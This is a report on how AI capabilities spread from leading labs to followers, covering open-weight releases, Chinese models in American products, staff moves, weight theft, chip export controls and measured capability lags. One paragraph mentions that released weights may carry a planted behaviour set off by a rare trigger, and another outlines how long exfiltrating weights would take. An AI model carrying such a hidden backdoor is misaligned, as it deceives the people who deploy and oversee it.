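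Chinese laboratories now publish much of what the leading companies withhold. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes them as deliberately building on one another's work, which helps good methods become standard quickly. American firms use these methods too. The maker of the programming tool Cursor trained its 2026 model with a variant of one of these methods, GRPO, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab based part of the design of its model Inkling largely on DeepSeek-V3.

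A leader that publishes nothing still has to sell its product, and customers can see what the product does. If o1 is typical, secrecy about a method delays followers by months. The delay may be longer for methods that aren't obvious from the product, such as a cheaper way to run experiments.

### What a downloader gets, and why firms give weights away

Anyone with enough chips can start using released weights the same day. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted at the time that R1's licence allowed commercial use and let people train new models on its outputs. Running a released model can require many chips, however. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from early 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

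Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the training data, the failed experiments or the next version. They also can't tell from the weights whether someone planted a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, raises this risk without accusing any Chinese developer of it. It notes that planted behaviour can survive further training.

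Firms that release weights usually hope to earn money from something else. Thinking Machines Lab lets anyone download Inkling's weights and sells a service, Tinker, on which customers can adapt the model without owning chips. Releasing weights can similarly help Alibaba sell more cloud computing and Nvidia sell more chips. It also helps Chinese developers reach American companies that won't send customer data to a server in China but may run a Chinese model on their own machines.

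A popular open model also attracts free research. Lambert recalls that when Meta's Llama was the best open model available, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and the results influenced later models. They have since moved to Alibaba's Qwen, whose share of newly published adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures that Sequoia Capital quotes. Openness can help with recruitment too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that sharing work earns respect and makes a company attractive to technical people.

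Chinese state policy is another reason. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models in American business. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and describes state investment funds and subsidised compute that help developers bear heavy losses. It also quotes researchers at a state academy who wrote about creating lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

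The State Council's instruction is good evidence that the government wants open releases, but weaker evidence that it causes them. Chinese companies would have the same commercial reasons to release weights without the instruction, and American and French start-ups release them too. The chairmen were also arguing for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure.

### Chinese weights in American products

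Anysphere, which makes Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that users soon noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi, and that Anysphere confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. A company executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much compute to build on the base model as Moonshot had used to train it.

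The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains those additions. The team compared possible base models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5, first on a large collection of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, more training on code led to higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software, which Cursor considered comparable to the best systems then available.

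Thinking Machines instead trained its model Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. This fine-tuning prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which ran for more than 30 million attempts and used most of the compute spent after pretraining. The company released Inkling on July 15, 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The table gives some of the scores the company published.

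| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 53.3% |
| The same exam, with tools | 46.0% | 50.2% | 64.5% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| Working at a command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

Inkling roughly matched Kimi, the older model used in its training, and both were far behind Fable 5. The scores can't show how much of Inkling's ability came from Kimi. Thinking Machines says the training stage that used Kimi took a small fraction of the compute.

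Sequoia Capital focuses more on the legal difference. Thinking Machines could train on Kimi's outputs, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid the same use of GPT or Claude. If Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's accusations suggest it may have, then some of what Anthropic paid to develop reached an American competitor lawfully through China. That first step is unproven, because nobody has shown which exchanges with Claude were used to train which Kimi model. Sequoia has an interest in the argument, since it proposes that leading firms sell training rights to Western companies, and venture firms back many of the companies that would buy them.

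Other businesses use the models without building new ones. Airbnb told the House committees that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash reported that it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The committees did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. They concluded that such use is widespread but hard to track, because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product.

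Some releases now come with conditions. Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. A Cursor customer quoted the clause in the company's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked why the launch announcement had not mentioned Kimi. Moonshot did not object publicly and described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

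The House committees say newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, but had announced no final policy. If they restricted access, products built on copies already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind, unless American or European developers released comparable models.

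### What departing staff take with them

Employees know things that neither papers nor weights contain, such as which experiments failed and how to stop a large training run from breaking down. A new employer can benefit from that knowledge within days. The knowledge also often spreads without anyone changing jobs. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff will chat with friends about the latest technical secrets of their models.

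California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that for Google DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. So at least some of the knowledge that departing staff carry has gone mainly to Anthropic, which is now a leading firm.

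Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year. These figures don't cover moves between American firms, but they suggest that leading American firms now gain less from foreign talent and that followers in other countries may find it easier to keep good people.

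Investors can speed up this channel by paying staff to leave and compete. Anthropic began that way. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and it was soon valued in the billions, according to Digital Journal's *AI firms dominate the most valuable startups hitting unicorn status*. With experienced staff and plenty of money, the company was able to release Inkling 17 months after it was founded. Inkling is a competitive open-weight model but was not at the frontier.

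In *The Virgin Unicorns*, Etzioni compares AI start-ups with high valuations but no revenue to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research that may fail. He points out that biotech investors usually pay in instalments as scientific results arrive, while investors in these AI companies don't. The AI founders' knowledge therefore has to justify much of the price at the outset.

Trade-secret law offers the former employer some protection, but it may do little against a rival that hires its staff, as a recent case shows. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had intended to join OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had poached staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees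 who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had also not alleged facts showing that the employees used stolen secrets once at OpenAI (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026).

xAI revised its complaint and lost again on June 15. This time Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. She dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI can't file it again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets, as Konduparty (2026) reported.

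The rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether any former employee had taken files. A firm can still sue someone who copies its code, but it can do much less about an engineer who remembers that an approach failed and tells a new employer not to try it. This makes staff mobility an important way for capabilities to spread, but because the most important knowledge leaves no record, its effect is hard to measure.

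### Stealing weights

Someone who stole a leading developer's weights would have its model without having to train one. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying would take almost four months, giving its security staff more time to notice.

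*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five levels of security. A developer at a given level can probably stop the attackers listed beside that level and any weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
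| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND team judged that no developer could reach Level 5 security in 2024, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from government security agencies. Better security also makes research slower and less convenient, so a firm in a close race has a reason to delay it.

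In the clearest proven case of espionage, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied thousands of pages of documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Such documents could help a follower build better computing systems, but the follower would still have to train its own models.

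In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model. Both leaks came from people who already had access, so a developer that shares its weights with outsiders depends on their security as well as its own.

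The House committees' report describes China as using "stolen intelligence" to catch up, but its evidence is that Chinese developers harvested model outputs through fraudulent accounts. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

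None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such weights have been stolen, because a government that stole them would have good reason to hide it, and the developer might never find out. Even a successful thief would have to keep stealing to keep up with the developer, since the weights of one model don't contain the methods for making the next.

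## Chips, rented computing power and export controls

A follower that has learned a leader's methods still needs chips to use them. The leaders' spending helps, because it pays for better chips and for data centres that other companies can rent. But the leaders also buy so many chips that they raise the price for everyone else. The United States also restricts which chips Chinese followers can buy and, since November 2026, which they can rent.

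### What the race builds, and what it costs to rent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold the next year. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit for comparing chips and data centres. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

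OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied American developers together probably had less than half. Cloud companies rent out much of the rest, so a start-up can use chips bought because of the AI race without building a data centre.

Renting computing power got much cheaper as supply grew. An hour on an H100 GPU cost around $8 in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike* (2026). By October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. The two prices may be for different kinds of rental, so comparing them probably overstates the fall.

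The one-year price then rose, reaching $2.35 in March 2026. In five months, the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, increased from about $118 million to $163 million. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 chips of the H100's generation, half the suppliers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

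Prices kept rising through the autumn. Renting an H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, cost 160% more in October than in January, and renting an H100 cost 35% more, according to Ornn Data figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian article that also uses Ornn's data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the increases at 143% and 54%. It adds that H100 prices fell about 23% early in the year, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing. The type of contract may explain that difference.

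The cloud company Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go prices on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The B200 and B300 are newer and faster chips.

| Nvidia chip | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

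Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the tight market. Big AI laboratories sign contracts of four or five years for tens of thousands of chips at a time, while smaller developers mostly rent for one to three years. In 2026 the big laboratories also began renting on these shorter terms and renewed their contracts for old H100s, which would otherwise have become available to others. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

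The leaders were only partly responsible for the higher price of computing power. Memory became so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. The popularity of open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM also added to demand, so followers' success raises the price they themselves pay.

Even at Nebius's new price, renting an H100 costs little more than half what it did in early 2024, so smaller developers have probably gained more from the computing capacity added during the race than they have lost to competition for it. That could change if the largest developers' share of compute grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, leaving a much smaller share for others to rent.

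### How large the gap with China is

IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting chips that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that publishes on AI risk. It expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

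*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a much smaller ratio of five to one, with three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. That count is older and groups machines by location, which is weak evidence of who uses them.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its cost at $6.4 billion and its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

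Epoch AI had no official figures, so it worked from satellite images, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. The researchers counted and measured the site's cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and from that inferred how much electricity the computers draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. The power estimate is therefore firmer than the chip estimate.

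China has plenty of electricity, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Huawei's. A Chinese site using Huawei chips would therefore have only about 40% of the computing capacity of an American site using Nvidia's with the same power supply. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too.

Huawei has trouble making enough chips because its suppliers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to the processor very quickly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China makes little of the memory itself, and Chinese-made memory went into only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower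 substitutes.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Epoch also expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times the domestic supply, it would roughly match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about a ninth of Nvidia's computing power. With domestic memory alone, it would produce about 1%, by the same calculation.

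Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not make enough chips even for China and had no plan for a full international launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Another reason for Chinese developers to prefer Nvidia for training is the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

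### How Chinese developers get American chips

Some purchases are legal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By May 11 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If each chip matches an H100, together they would have almost 11 times Horinger's capacity.

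None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 sales to China. Beijing had told Chinese companies to hold off on buying them because it wanted to protect its own chip industry. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards, made for gaming and design, fall just under the export limits.

Smugglers also bring advanced chips into China. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. The trade is fairly open within China. The United States has restricted sales of the H100 to China since 2022, but in October a Chinese provider quoted a price for renting out 128 H100 machines under a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*.

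Chinese companies get more computing power by renting it abroad than by any other route. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of them in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They carried the training data on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

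Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) mentions US accusations that Moonshot trained models partly on restricted American chips in other countries, including Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Even if they are true, Moonshot might not have broken the rules in force at the time. As BIS reads them, those rules already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. They were much less clear about whether a company renting a smaller share needed one.

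Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is suspected of helping to provide restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On October 29, 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A listing restricts what suppliers can sell to a company, but it is not a court finding that the company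 smuggled anything.

### From selling chips to renting them

BIS has expanded the controls mostly by closing gaps in them. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. A year later it adjusted the performance limits and extended the requirement to Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

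In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and limited how many each country could buy. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The announcement left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

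BIS had long advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It changed this position with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

The new rule applies when a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule treats companies from Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under American arms embargoes the same way, along with subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

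For example, a Malaysian data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a Beijing start-up would be well over the limit. A supplier that knew of the arrangement would need a licence before shipping the chips. If the chips were already installed, the data centre would need a licence, even if its owner were American. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

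Splitting the order between data centres doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS adds together their capacity if they share work as a single system. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the start-up also can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary or paying someone else to train the model. If the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

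Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. The main exemption from the limit on renting computing power covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those behind online shops and video feeds.

The limit is so low that 750 H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be enough to run models for customers or do small experiments, but training a large model this way would be very awkward.

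The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rentals. The bill would let Commerce require a licence for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it, but it had not become law by December 2026.

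### The bills in Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act is closer to becoming law. Under the version introduced in the House, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block them. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A revised version from November goes further, with a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese users reach them remotely.

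Its supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, together with two other measures. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and Senator Elizabeth Warren describes it as tagging chips so officials can tell which country they go to. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, which provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include all three provisions in the defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final version, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia and AMD had asked the White House in September to help remove the chip provisions.

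### Whether the controls work

Chinese developers behave as though chips are scarce. They have flown hard drives to Malaysia and adapted gaming cards, and in September DeepSeek announced a switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) argues that DeepSeek had no choice, because no new advanced American chips were reaching China. Enforcement also seems to matter. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export them, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

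Rental prices inside China are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. The October quote for H100s was 14.58 yuan an hour, or roughly $2 at 7 yuan to the dollar. Another Chinese provider's quote for a one-year lease was only slightly higher, and below the $2.35 that one-year contracts cost elsewhere in March. Smuggled H100s are apparently not especially expensive. China may have a much greater shortage of the newest chips, and of sites with enough chips for a very large training run.

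The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how long the controls delay Chinese laboratories. If compute grows threefold a year and methods improve sixfold, giving those laboratories four times as much compute would shorten their lag by a little under six months. On its own, that would close most of a gap of about seven months, but not all of it. Large legal chip sales could have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

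Critics of the export controls argue that scarcity has led Chinese laboratories to do more with fewer chips, and they usually cite DeepSeek. Such efficiency gains weaken the controls' effect on China but don't remove the American advantage, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American firms can apply the same savings to far more compute.

Nvidia and AMD argue instead that broad restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips faster. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA also expects China to build advanced chips eventually, given its money and talent, and thinks restricting sales gains only a few years. She may well be right about the long run. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying H200s after Washington agreed to sell them, which suggests that it would pursue its own chips with or without the controls. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more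 chips, though in the short run a ban costs it less than it might seem, because other customers want all the chips they can get.

China can also retaliate, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles, drones and other high-tech products. In 2025 President Trump and President Xi agreed a truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies in return for lower tariffs. Beijing's leverage had already stopped a proposed American rule that would have sanctioned many more Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in September 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the same report that American data centres depend on many Chinese components, so retaliation could slow the leading AI companies as well.

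The November rule raises that risk, and it will be hard to police because it requires checking who uses the chips in data centres across Southeast Asia and Japan. It could also complicate diplomacy. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that if the United States wants China's cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and blacklistings.

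## How far behind the followers are

Chip controls and defences against distillation are both meant to keep followers behind, and they are hard to judge without knowing how far behind the followers already are. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take a follower's score on a test and find when a leader's model first reached that score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for major open-weight releases since May 2024. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

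Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag, measured from the date Fable 5.1 reached 337, had grown to 93 days.

Between releases, a follower's lag grows by one day every day. Suppose a follower releases a new model every 120 days, and each is 64 days behind on release. Its lag climbs from 64 days at each release to 184 just before the next, and averages 124 days. Averaging over every day therefore gives nearly twice the lag measured only on release days.

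Rankings also go out of date. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September in Artificial Analysis' rankings because American firms had released better models, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

The frontier also moves in jumps, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in lag. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on the Progress Index, 14 points below Kimi's 337. But Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 in early June, and no public closed model reached 337 until Fable 5.1 in September. Ergo was therefore 84 days further behind than Kimi.

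All of these are what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls backward-looking gaps. People usually want to know the forward-looking gap, the time until a follower matches the leader's current best model, but that has to be forecast. Kimi's 93 days don't imply that an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 within 93 days of its release, since a leader's latest advance may be unusually large or hard to copy.

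### The main estimates

Raschka's method gives lags of about two to six months on release day. Epoch AI has made similar estimates with its own indexes, and so has the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table adds a comparison of 17 separate tests from 2026. A private test is one whose questions are not public.

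| Followers and measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Progress Index, on release day | May 2024 to December 2026 | 2 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's general index, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models, Epoch AI's general index, average | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models, nine public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, eight private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
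| Open-weight models, AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

Epoch AI's four-month average uses a generous definition of catching up. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score with a margin of error. To account for this error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times using random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

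Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, for example, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 153.7. Their margins of error overlap widely, so Kimi would probably count as having caught up, even though its best estimate is lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This stricter rule is very close to Raschka's, although Epoch AI applied it to every day from January 1 to May 28 and Raschka mostly reports release days.

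The seven-month figure is the average lag for Chinese models, rather than for open-weight models as a group. Chinese developers were much further behind in 2023 and early 2024, which raises their average. Llama was among the best open-weight models in that period. Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag had varied between 4 and 14 months. Since mid-2024 the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the Chinese and open-weight lags have been nearly the same.

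The researchers who compared 17 tests used score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open one doing so. This gave them about 110 usable gaps. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. Because not every tester had tried every important model, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge which gaps were reliable, and the researchers overruled some of its decisions.

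AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with simulated company networks that models attacked on their own. The best open-weight model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

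The lag can differ between skills even for a single model. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on the Progress Index, but a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in hacking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot, K3's developer, said the model was comparable to the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

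Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. In the 17-test comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. AISI's comparison includes leaders' models only up to February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and it warned that open-weight models might not match them as quickly.

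### Known tests, hidden models and cheap attempts

In the 17-test comparison, the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers train their models towards tests they know. A developer can train on similar problems, keep whichever version of its model scores best, or fail to remove the test's questions from its training data. Closed developers do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively. Private tests are probably the better guide for customers whose work is unfamiliar to the models.

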